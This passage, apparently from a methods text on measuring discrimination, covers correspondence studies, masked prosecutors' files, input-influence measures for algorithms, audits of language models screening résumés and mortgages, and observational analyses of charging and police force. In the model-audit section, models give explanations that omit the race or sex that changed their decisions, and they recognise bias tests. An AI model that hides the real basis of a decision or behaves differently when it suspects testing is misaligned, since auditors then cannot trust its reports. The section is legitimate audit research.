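Suppose the regulator drafts several thousand realistic loan applications herself, tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it mentions the minority religion, and sends them to the officers. In the lender's model, the coin replaces the equation for A, and her drafting replaces the equation for W and the link between religion and region, so only the officers' equation for D remains in place.

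Because the coin is independent of everything else in the files and of the officers' moods, the difference in approval rates between the two sets of files estimates the officers' −10 points, subject to chance error. The regulator doesn't need to know why minority applicants earn less or why most of them grew up in the north, and a wrong theory about either would not bias her result.

The experiment gives only the all-else-equal effect. She can't use it to measure the eight points that run through income or the six that run through region, because she has cut the links that produce them. If she also randomised income, she would find that a steady income raises the chance of approval by 40 points, but she would still need real records to learn that 50% of the minority and 70% of the majority have a steady income. Whether the all-else-equal effect is the right contrast depends on the legal question.

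### How a correspondence study works

Researchers first ran such experiments with trained testers, one from each group, who applied for the same job in person. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan list three drawbacks: matched testers are never identical, they know what the study is looking for, and the expense keeps samples small. A *correspondence study* avoids these problems by sending written applications from fictitious applicants.

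Researchers first build the files. Bertrand and Mullainathan used real résumés that people in Boston and Chicago had posted on two job sites. They removed the names and swapped schools and employers between the cities so that no file described a real job seeker. They then sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker groups and added extras, such as volunteering or an honour, to the stronger ones.

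To signal race, the researchers chose first names that were much more common among one race than the other in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. They asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name and dropped the names that people didn't reliably connect with a race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are distinctively black names by frequency, but many people don't perceive them that way. The researchers usually sent two stronger and two weaker résumés in response to each job advertisement, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a black-sounding name.

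Between July 2001 and May 2002, the team sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 Sunday newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. The results therefore describe employers who advertise, not those who hire through acquaintances.

Estimation is the easiest step. Employers called back 6.45% of the applicants with black-sounding names and 9.65% of those with white-sounding names, a difference of −3.20 percentage points. With n1 and n0 résumés in the two groups and callback rates p1 and p0, the standard error is

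√[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0]

With 2,435 résumés in each group, the standard error is 0.78 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.7 to −1.7. The formula treats the résumés as independent, but an employer who has already filled the job will ignore all four it receives. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the gap remained significant when they allowed for correlation within employers or within first names.

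Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned white- or black-sounding names to fictitious résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every ten sent, compared with about one for every fifteen for those with black-sounding names. They estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience would.

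### What a name and a callback can show

A name can suggest class as well as race, so an employer who passes over Lakisha may be reacting to a name that sounds working-class. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the average education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship between that average and callbacks. They also assigned addresses at random. A better neighbourhood raised callbacks, but it didn't help black-sounding names more than white-sounding ones. One might expect it to help black-sounding names more if employers were using names to guess class.

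These checks help, but they can't fully separate the signals of race and class. If employers attach the same class stereotype to every distinctively black name, comparing one such name with another won't reveal it. The names also don't represent the many black Americans whose own names don't indicate race.

The size and even the direction of the measured gap can also depend on how strong the researcher makes the files. The racial gap was 2.3 points among weaker résumés and 4.1 among stronger ones, though the difference between those figures is only slightly larger than its standard error. James Heckman had given a theoretical reason to expect such variation. Suppose employers are more likely to call applicants with a better chance of clearing some bar, and believe that two groups have the same average ability but that one is more varied. Let the unseen part of ability have a spread of 1 in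 the less varied group and 1.5 in the other. If the files fall one unit short of the bar, the chances are 16% and 25%, so employers favour the more varied group. If the files exceed the bar by one unit, the chances are 84% and 75%, so they favour the less varied group. An employer who acts on such a belief is still treating people differently because of race.

A callback gap is good evidence about the first stage of hiring but weak evidence about later stages. Bertrand and Mullainathan expected fewer interviews to lead to fewer job offers, but they could not estimate a gap in hiring or pay. An employer might also discriminate only at the interview, where a correspondence study can't detect it.

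### Which employers discriminate

A regulator can learn little about any single employer from four résumés. To decide which companies to investigate, it needs repeated tests of each company. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes an experiment designed to provide them. The researchers chose 108 large companies from the Fortune 500 and their subsidiaries, and sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with a distinctively black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other.

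The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.17. A white name raised the contact rate by 9%, compared with 50% in the 2004 study. These results don't establish a trend over time, because the two studies tested different kinds of employers and the later applicants received nearly three times as many replies. The high reply rate suggests that employers found the invented applicants believable.

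The spread between companies takes more work to estimate. An overall error of 0.17 points implies an error of roughly 1.8 points for one company of average size, so the 108 measured gaps would vary a good deal even if every company behaved identically. Kline and colleagues subtract this noise. Apart from a small adjustment for the number of companies, their estimate is

(true spread)² = variance of the measured gaps − average squared standard error

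The result is equivalent to multiplying the gaps at two different jobs in the same company and averaging over all such pairs. Luck at one job is unrelated to luck at another, so only what the company's jobs have in common remains. The corrected standard deviation between companies is 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap.

The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with black names, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one of the 23. Industry explained roughly half of the variation in contact gaps between companies. Gaps were smaller at federal contractors and at companies where calls came from a central office, but nobody assigned those features at random, so centralising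 recruitment might not reduce a company's gap.

Men and women had almost exactly the same contact rate overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the effects cancelled out in the average, as they did for the coin-tossing lender.

Kline and colleagues also tested whether contact rates differed among first names of the same race and sex, and could not reject the hypothesis that the rates were equal. They consider it legally disparate treatment when an employer responds to a name's perceived race, whatever the employer's reason. They doubt that the statistics alone would win a lawsuit, but think the statistics could help agencies decide which employers to investigate.

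### Prosecutors' files with race altered or masked

Researchers can't test prosecutors' charging decisions by sending them invented arrests, but they can ask prosecutors what they would do in a hypothetical case. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, gave 467 prosecutors police reports about a hypothetical crime. According to the University of Utah's *Baughman Co-Authors Study on Prosecutors' Race and Class Biases*, the reports were the same except that the suspect was black or white, and a fast-food worker or an accountant. Neither race nor class had a detectable effect on the prosecutors' decisions.

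This is evidence against a large, uniform bias in how prosecutors read such a file, but it is weaker evidence about daily practice. The participants had volunteered, had time to think, and knew that nobody would go to jail. One hypothetical crime also can't represent the cases where a charge is a close call, and prosecutors' opposite leanings could cancel out in the average.

In a masking experiment, the researcher hides a trait such as race in real case files, rather than changing it, and observes whether decisions change. If the lender's officers could not learn an applicant's religion from any part of the file, the disparity would shrink from −24 points to −14, and the ten-point difference would measure their response to religion. No one has to invent a file or choose a name, and every case has a realistic combination of traits. The comparison is most reliable when the masked cases are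 chosen at random, since the mix of cases can otherwise change between periods.

Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, built a program that removes race-related details from written accounts of arrests, and introduced it at a large American district attorney's office. They found little evidence that prosecutors had treated suspects differently by race before the masking began, and the program did not substantially change charging rates. Harvard Kennedy School's *Blind Charging* reports pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County, California, covering thousands of cases. It also reports redaction close to the theoretical limit, which exists because prosecutors need some facts, such as the alleged offence, that are correlated with race.

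If masking the files doesn't change the charging rate, prosecutors may never have used race, or they may still be guessing it from hints in the file. Testing whether readers can guess the suspect's race from the masked file helps to distinguish these explanations. Masking also doesn't change what happened at earlier stages, so if police officers describe black suspects as more aggressive, the prosecutor still reads that description after the name is removed.

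Results from two offices in one state may not hold nationally, and a larger test is under way. In a trial registration also called *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) plan a randomized test of whether masking reduces bias, whether it changes charging rates for everyone, and how much time it takes. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy funding the trial, lists sites in Missouri, Washington and California (*Blind Justice RCT*).

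### Querying an algorithm

An algorithm is easier to test than a prosecutor because it can read the same file thousands of times. Changing one input in one file answers a question about one applicant. A regulator also needs to summarise many such changes, and Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed a measure for this in 2016, which they called *quantitative input influence*. For an input i, it is

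ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

X stands for the inputs of real applicants. In X₋ᵢUᵢ, the analyst replaces input i with a random draw from the values that input takes in the population and keeps the rest. Q is the quantity she wants to explain, such as one applicant's chance of approval, a group's approval rate or the disparity between two groups.

Suppose the lender replaces its officers with a program that follows their equation exactly. Let Q be the total disparity, with applicants grouped by their real religion even when the program receives a random one.

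| Input replaced at random | Disparity that remains | Influence of the input |
|---|---|---|
| None | −24 | |
| Religion | −14 | −10 |
| Steady income | −16 | −8 |
| Region | −18 | −6 |

The three influences add up to −24 only because the lender's equation is a simple sum. Another program might refuse anybody who has either a listed postcode or a listed school. For an applicant with both, replacing either input alone never reverses the refusal, so each seems to have no influence. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomise sets of inputs. They add inputs to the set one by one, record how much each addition changes Q, and average over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit.

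Like an experiment on officers, the method doesn't require knowing what determined applicants' religion or income. But random replacement can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and a complex program's response to such a file may be weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

Proxies cause a more serious problem. Suppose the lender deletes religion from the program, which now takes 12.5 points off the approval chance of anyone who attended a certain type of school. If 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority attended one, the school rule contributes 12.5 × 0.8 = 10 points to the disparity. The total is still −24, yet changing an applicant's religion has no effect, since the program never receives it. The analyst can find the school input's influence of −10, but she can't determine from queries alone whether school is a stand-in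 for religion or a fair sign of ability to repay. For that she needs information from outside the program about who attends these schools and whether their former pupils repay less often.

In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) randomise whether people receive a treatment, such as an advertisement, and estimate its effect on each person. They also do not use a causal diagram. Their experiment shows how a decision affects people, whereas changing the file shows what caused the algorithm's decision.

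### Language models as recruiters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read a whole résumé, so they can pick up a protected attribute from a name, a pronoun or a college society. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the correspondence design of Kline and colleagues to 14 models from eight developers. The study used 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the models decided whether to offer a phone screen.

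Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, which they think reflects changes in training. However, their older generation consists of a single model, and the experiment did not vary training.

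The averages do not show how often the two candidates in a pair received different answers. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. It favoured the black-named candidate in about 9% of all pairs and the white-named one in about 6%. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model this erratic might also change its answer when one white name is swapped for another. Testing such swaps would show how much of the 15% is noise.

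A bare name and a yes-or-no question don't resemble how a company would use a model. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested more realistic prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the gaps were close to zero. They then kept the warnings and added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Across all tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured black and female candidates.

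Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so they probably don't explain the direction of the effect. The models' written reasoning didn't help an auditor detect the effect, which showed up only when the two versions of a résumé were compared. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

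Newer models showed less evidence of discrimination, though they were tested under different conditions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, black names changed the shortlisting rate by −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

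In part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether models notice that they are being tested. When asked to rank one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally, and when asked afterwards, they usually described the task as a bias test. The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. In a second design, the researchers hid the comparison by giving the names to candidates of different quality and balancing the combinations over many rankings. They found no racial effect there either, although being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places.

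These results don't refute Karvonen and Marks. The 2026 prompts were short and left out the company details that had produced the gaps in 2025. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and its rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out gaps of the size reported in earlier work. Neither study provides direct evidence for a company that uses a newer model with a long prompt about its culture and a strict quota.

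### The choice of cue

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read each version both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert, for a planned total of 1,490,400 requests. Average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female versions across all ten combinations of model and role.

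But the male and female versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. The men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe candidates. Keita and colleagues tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés with four of the models. With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one in the expert's. The masculine wording raised it in every case. Much of the apparent effect of sex therefore came from adjectives the researchers had supplied. Whether to count that part depends on whether the investigator wants the comparison to include such differences in wording.

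Gao and colleagues found that later models preferred women for interviews, while this study found that models estimated higher salaries for men. The two studies used different models and prompts, but they also measured different outputs, and a test that finds no discrimination in one output doesn't rule it out in another.

Different cues for the same group can give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of measured bias varied with the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that cues also differ in how strongly a model links them to a group. Without any cue, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 inferred that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown".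 Adding a white-sounding name may therefore change little for the first two models, so an auditor should check what a model infers without a cue before treating a small gap as evidence of fairness.

Removing names from résumés may not stop a model from using race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to the historically black colleges Howard or Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, but the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was part of the reason.

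### A lending audit without names

The largest gaps appeared in a lending audit that never stated an applicant's race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) took real mortgage applications from five states, all from neighbourhoods with many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. It made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. Four small open models judged both versions in each of the 8,373 pairs under four different instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

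With no instruction about bias, three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones, a gap of 20.6 points before rounding. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority one, which gives an applicant more to fix before trying again. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it.

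Real lenders had refused all of these applications, so the sample contains no easy approvals and the gaps may not hold for ordinary applicants. The prompt also stated the minority share of the neighbourhood as a number, which a careful lender would leave out. The design is still informative as a test of proxies, because the files did not state the applicant's race and a regulator could not have tested for discrimination by changing race alone.

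Llama-3.1-8B also favoured black names more than any other model did in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. The same model can favour black candidates in one task and mark down minority neighbourhoods in another, so neither result justifies calling the model biased for or against a group.

### From a model to a deployed system

Employers and lenders use a model together with a particular prompt, a cut-off and usually a person who reads the output, and each of these can change a disparity. A cut-off can magnify a small gap, as it did for the employer in *Mind the Gap*, and a recruiter can remove one by overruling the model. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. An audit of a general-purpose model would be poor evidence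 in such a case unless the product uses that model with similar instructions.

An investigator with access to the system can run randomised files through the company's exact prompt and cut-off. She can then randomise what the recruiters see, including the model's score, to find out how far they follow it. Without access, she can still send matched applications through the company's website and count the replies. This measures the combined effect of software and staff, so she can't tell which of them produced a gap in replies.

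## Comparing similar cases in records of past decisions

An experiment shows how decision-makers respond to files now, but a regulator who wants to know why the lender refused people over the past ten years often has only the records, and some of the officers who made those decisions may have left. The usual method for studying such records, *benchmark analysis*, compares decisions about members of two groups whose files are otherwise alike. Researchers have applied it to lending, hiring, evictions, health care and policing.

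The method works on the invented lender's records. Among applicants from the south with a steady income, the officers approved 70% of the minority and 80% of the others. The gap is also ten points for the other three combinations of region and income, so the comparison gives the same −10 points that the experiment would. It works because, apart from religion, only region and income both influence the officers and differ between the groups. A regulator who uses records instead of an experiment has to argue that no other factor does both.

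Records also leave people out. A prosecutor's files cover only people the police arrested, and the police may have discriminated in deciding whom to arrest.

### Choosing the stage

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) shows how to measure discrimination by prosecutors even if the police discriminated earlier. An officer perceives a person's race on the street, and a prosecutor perceives it later, from the officer's report. Editing the report after the arrest could change only the prosecutor's perception. The arrest comes before that perception, so the perception can't have affected it.

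Let S = 1 if the police arrest someone and D = 1 if the prosecutor brings charges. A is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it, with a1 for black and a0 for white, and D(a) is the decision the prosecutor would make on perceiving race a. The estimand is the *second-stage effect*:

E[D(a1) − D(a0) | S = 1]

E stands for an average, here over the people the police actually arrested. The effect excludes everything the police did, and it closely matches a disparate-treatment claim against the prosecutor's office.

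The *total effect* covers both decisions:

E[D(a1, S(a1)) − D(a0, S(a0))]

For the total effect, the officer and the prosecutor both perceive the same race, and the average is over everyone the police consider arresting. People they let go count as not charged. Suppose an officer arrests a black man he would have let go if he had perceived him as white. If the prosecutor then charges the man, the case adds to the total effect, even if she treats all files alike.

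Neither estimand has a natural starting point. Gaebler and colleagues note that the combined effect of race on arrest and charging is a total effect if the process starts when an officer stops someone, but a second-stage effect if it starts when the officer first notices that person. An analyst could go back further, to the decision to patrol a neighbourhood or even to the race of a child's parents. The label matters less than stating when perceived race changes and which people the average includes.

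### Subset ignorability and overlap

Let X be everything else the analyst has on record about a case. The analyst can estimate the second-stage effect from the files of arrested people alone if two conditions hold.

*Subset ignorability* is the condition that, for both values of a,

D(a) ⊥ A | X, S = 1

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition means that, among arrested people with the same X, black and white people would be charged at the same rate if the prosecutor perceived them all as black, and also if she perceived them all as white. It generally fails if prosecutors rely on something that the analyst lacks and that differs between the groups. For example, prosecutors may read witness statements that are missing from the data and are more common in cases with white suspects. A missing factor does not violate the condition if it is equally common in both groups' otherwise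 similar cases.

*Overlap* is the condition that 0 < P(A = a1 | X = x, S = 1) < 1 for every x that occurs. Overlap fails if the police arrest only black people for some offence, because there are then no white cases for comparison. An analyst can check overlap in the data, but not subset ignorability.

Gaebler and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, the second-stage effect equals

Σ_x [P(D=1 | a1, x, S=1) − P(D=1 | a0, x, S=1)] P(x | S=1)

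If the prosecutor perceived all arrested people with X = x as black, then by subset ignorability she would charge them at the same rate as the black people among them. That rate is the charging rate in the records for black people with X = x, and overlap guarantees that there are some. The same reasoning applies to white people, and averaging over x gives the formula.

The estimator follows the formula in three steps:

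1. Sort the arrested people into groups with the same X.
2. In each group, subtract the white charging rate from the black one.
3. Average these differences, weighting each by the group's share of all arrests.

If a group has share s, charging rates c1 and c0, and n1 black and n0 white members, the standard error is

√ Σ s² [c1(1 − c1)/n1 + c0(1 − c0)/n0]

### A simulated prosecutor's office

Gaebler and colleagues test the method on a simulated county, where they know the true answer. Of the people whom the police encounter, 30% are black. Officers see 30% of the white people and 20% of the black people making a drug deal (B = 1). An earlier drug conviction (C = 1) is on record for 30% of the white people and 40% of the black people. R = 1 means that the officer's report describes a deal. With A = 1 for a black person, the probabilities are:

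- Arrest: 0.1 + 0.3B + 0.2A
- A report that describes a deal, after an arrest: 0.2 + 0.6B + 0.1A
- A charge, after an arrest: 0.2 + 0.4C + 0.2R + 0.2A

The police discriminate both in their arrests and in their reports. In the last equation, the true second-stage effect is 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Out of every 1,000 white people, the police arrest 120 dealers and 70 others, so 63% of the white people they arrest were dealing. Out of every 1,000 black people, they arrest 120 dealers and 240 others, so a third of the black people they arrest were dealing. The reports describe a deal for 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.632 = 57.9% of arrested white people and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.1 = 50.0% of arrested black people. Prosecutors receive weaker cases against black people because the police arrested them on less evidence.

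An analyst who has the convictions but not the reports will miss this difference. Her estimate is 0.20 + 0.20 × (0.500 − 0.579) = 0.184. The error is an *omitted-variable bias*, and in a simple additive model like this one it equals

(effect of the missing factor on the decision) × (difference in that factor between the groups, among otherwise similar cases)

The bias can also exaggerate discrimination. If the regulator's data on the lender did not include region, she would find −10 + (−10) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −16 points instead of −10.

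Once the analyst has the reports, the three steps give the right answer. Among people with no conviction and no deal in the report, prosecutors charge 20% of white people and 40% of black people. The gap is also 20 points in the other three groups. The table shows what happens when the arrest bias, the 0.2 in the first equation, doubles to 0.4.

| | Arrest bias 0.20 | Arrest bias 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
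| Arrested white people whose report describes a deal | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Arrested black people whose report describes a deal | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| Estimated charging effect without the reports | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| Estimated charging effect with the reports | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Total effect across arrest and charging | 0.165 | 0.290 |

If the analyst has the reports, the estimate stays correct however much the police discriminate, as long as some overlap remains, and the analyst doesn't need to know who was really dealing. But the total effect rises from 16.5 to 29 points, and the analyst can't detect that from the prosecutor's files. The 20 points also leave out the harm from slanted reports, because a prosecutor who trusts such a report passes on the officer's discrimination without adding any of her own.

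More data would not make up for the missing reports. Gaebler and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of arrest and charging bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time when the analysis included the reports, but only 1% to 30% of the time when it didn't.

### Regression and propensity scores

Real case files have dozens of fields, so few people share exactly the same X. Most analysts therefore use a regression, such as

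P(D = 1) = b0 + b1·A + b2·X

and treat b1 as the effect of race. This amounts to assuming that race adds the same number of points in every kind of case. If the assumption is wrong, b1 can differ from the three-step estimate even when X includes everything relevant. Suppose half of all arrests are for assault, where half of the suspects are black and race raises the chance of a charge by ten points. The other half are for drug offences, where 90% of the suspects are black and race has no effect. The three-step estimate is 5 points. The regression gives about 7.4, because it puts more weight on offences for which the police arrest many people of both races. A regression will also produce a figure where there is no overlap at all, by extrapolating from other cases.

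A *propensity score* reduces X to one number, P(A = a1 | X = x, S = 1), which is the share of black people among arrests with that kind of file. An analyst can compare black and white people with similar scores, or weight the white cases so that, as a group, they resemble the black ones. In medicine, the score measures how likely a patient was to receive a treatment, but here it only measures how typical a file is of black suspects. The score is still convenient for checking overlap, since files with scores close to 0 or 1 almost always belong to one group.

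All these methods rely on subset ignorability, so none of them can correct for a missing witness statement. They also treat every field in X as a fair reason for the decision, though some may not be.

### Felony arrests in one county

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their analysis of race covered 25,918 arrests, 14,686 of black people and 11,232 of non-Hispanic white people. The county had recorded Hispanic people as white, so the researchers used surnames to separate the two groups. The analysis of sex covered 34,871 arrests. The data included the alleged offence, criminal history, place and time, and whether the case involved a weapon, an elderly victim, a gang or body-camera footage. Most propensity scores were far from 0 and 1, so the groups being compared overlapped well.

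Prosecutors charged 51% of black suspects and 50% of white suspects, and 51% of men and 45% of women. In the regression, the effect of race was −0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.002), and the effect of being male was 0.025 (0.014 to 0.037). Prosecutors therefore charged men slightly more often than similar women, and black people about as often as similar white people.

The model predicted charging well. Given one charged and one uncharged case chosen at random, it ranked the charged one higher 86% of the time. But the data lacked some information prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers also asked how strong a missing factor would have to be to change their conclusions.

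They used a *sensitivity analysis* that Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published in 2020. It describes the missing factor by two numbers. R²_D is the share of the variation in charging that the factor explains after the model has used race and the recorded fields. R²_A is the share of the variation in race that it explains after the recorded fields. For n cases and a standard error SE, the most that the estimate can change is roughly

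SE × √n × √[R²_D × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)]

The interval for race implies a standard error of about 0.005, so the product of the first two terms is about 0.82. A missing factor that explained 1% of the remaining variation in each of charging and race could move the estimate by 0.8 points, enough to bring it to zero. The factor would have to explain about 7% of each to hide a true effect of five points against black suspects.

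To judge which values are realistic, Gaebler and colleagues measured the strength of the fields in their data. A missing factor as strong as criminal history, or as the presence of a weapon, could not reverse the sign of the estimate for either race or sex. One as strong as the alleged offence or the district could easily reverse the sign for race and would come close to reversing it for sex. In an extreme case, a factor as strong as all the fields except the offence could raise the race effect above 13 points.

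An estimate so close to zero can easily change sign, so the size of a possible hidden effect matters more. Gaebler and colleagues reasonably conclude that race and sex had limited effects on charging in this county. To hide a large effect, a missing factor would have to be strong and closely tied to race even after accounting for offence, district and history. The experiments that masked or altered race in prosecutors' files also found little effect. Still, the study can't rule out an effect of a few points, and it covers only one county. A 2014 study by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr followed nearly 40,000 people through the federal system and found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a main cause of racial gaps in sentencing.

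A policy can also burden one group heavily even if prosecutors treat suspects equally at the charging stage. The county's data included 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession by black or white suspects. Prosecutors charged 46% of them, at nearly the same rate for both races. Yet 464 of the 748 people charged (62%) were black, a much larger share than among the county's residents. A critic could argue that the policy of prosecuting possession has a disparate impact, and a second-stage effect of zero would not rebut that argument.

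### Police records and the people missing from them

Police use of force is a harder case. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, object that police records are a product of discrimination if officers decide by race whom to stop. Their analysis starts from the encounter, meaning any occasion when an officer sees a civilian, but the records contain only the encounters that led to a stop.

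In a hypothetical example of the problem, officers encounter 100 white and 100 minority civilians. In each group, 20 are committing an assault and 80 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone committing an assault, but only the minority jaywalkers. They use force in half of the assault stops and 5% of the jaywalking stops, regardless of race.

| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
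| Stops | 20 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 10 | 14 |
| Force per stop | 50% | 14% |
| Force per encounter | 10% | 14% |

Officers used force against four minority civilians whom they would not have stopped if those civilians had been white. But an analyst who has only the records, without the reason for each stop, will find that officers use force 36 percentage points less often against minorities.

Recording the offence helps only partly. Among assault stops, the gap in force is zero, which is the correct second-stage effect for those cases. The jaywalking stops include no white people to compare with, so overlap fails for the offence where the officers discriminate.

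Knox and colleagues correct the comparison with one additional number, ρ (rho), the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. For minority civilians whom the police stopped, the effect of race on force is

(observed gap) + ρ × (rate of force in white stops)

In the example this is −36 + 0.8 × 50 = 4 points, which is the right answer. For an average over the stops of both groups, an analyst can usually calculate only a range.

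The correction assumes that officers never use force without recording a stop and never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. It also assumes that race is as good as random across encounters with the same recorded context, such as place and time. Knox and colleagues further assume that force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory stops.

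Without that last assumption, the records can also exaggerate discrimination at the second stage. If officers used force in 60% of jaywalking stops, the records would show force in 58% of minority stops and 50% of white stops. That eight-point gap would suggest that officers treat the people they stop differently by race, although in this example they don't. The gap would also greatly understate the total effect, because officers would use force in 58% of encounters with minorities and 10% of encounters with white people.

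Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which Roland Fryer had studied in 2019 using the standard comparison with many controls. In those records, police used force against black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The standard comparison attributes about 10% of these incidents to race, and the corrected one attributes 39%. Knox and colleagues took ρ from earlier research on the same police force, which implied that about a third of the stops of black civilians were discriminatory. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in a table of estimates for black civilians, and that fixing it does not change their conclusions.

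Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid ρ by using a ratio. They divide the risk of force in an encounter with a minority civilian by the risk in one with a white civilian. This equals

(ratio of force per stop) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops ÷ minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

In the example, the ratio of force per stop is 14/50, or 0.28. There are five minority stops for each white one, but equal numbers of encounters, so the correction factor is 5. Multiplying 0.28 by 5 gives 1.4, the ratio of 14% to 10%. The factor can be much larger. If minorities account for 80% of stops but only 25% of encounters, the factor is 4 ÷ ⅓ = 12.

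For New York, Zhao and colleagues found that the standard comparison may understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more. But nobody counts encounters, so they used surveys of the population and of people's contact with the police. If officers patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, minorities make up a larger share of encounters than of residents, and their correction will be too big. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues suggest highway cameras as a better source, since they photograph every passing car. A researcher could link the number plates to police records and see which drivers the police did not stop.

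Zhao and colleagues also warn against inferring the overall effect of race on police use of force from an average over people the police stopped. They construct cases in which officers discriminate against minorities in both stops and use of force, yet the effect among those stopped appears to favour minorities.

### One decision-maker or two

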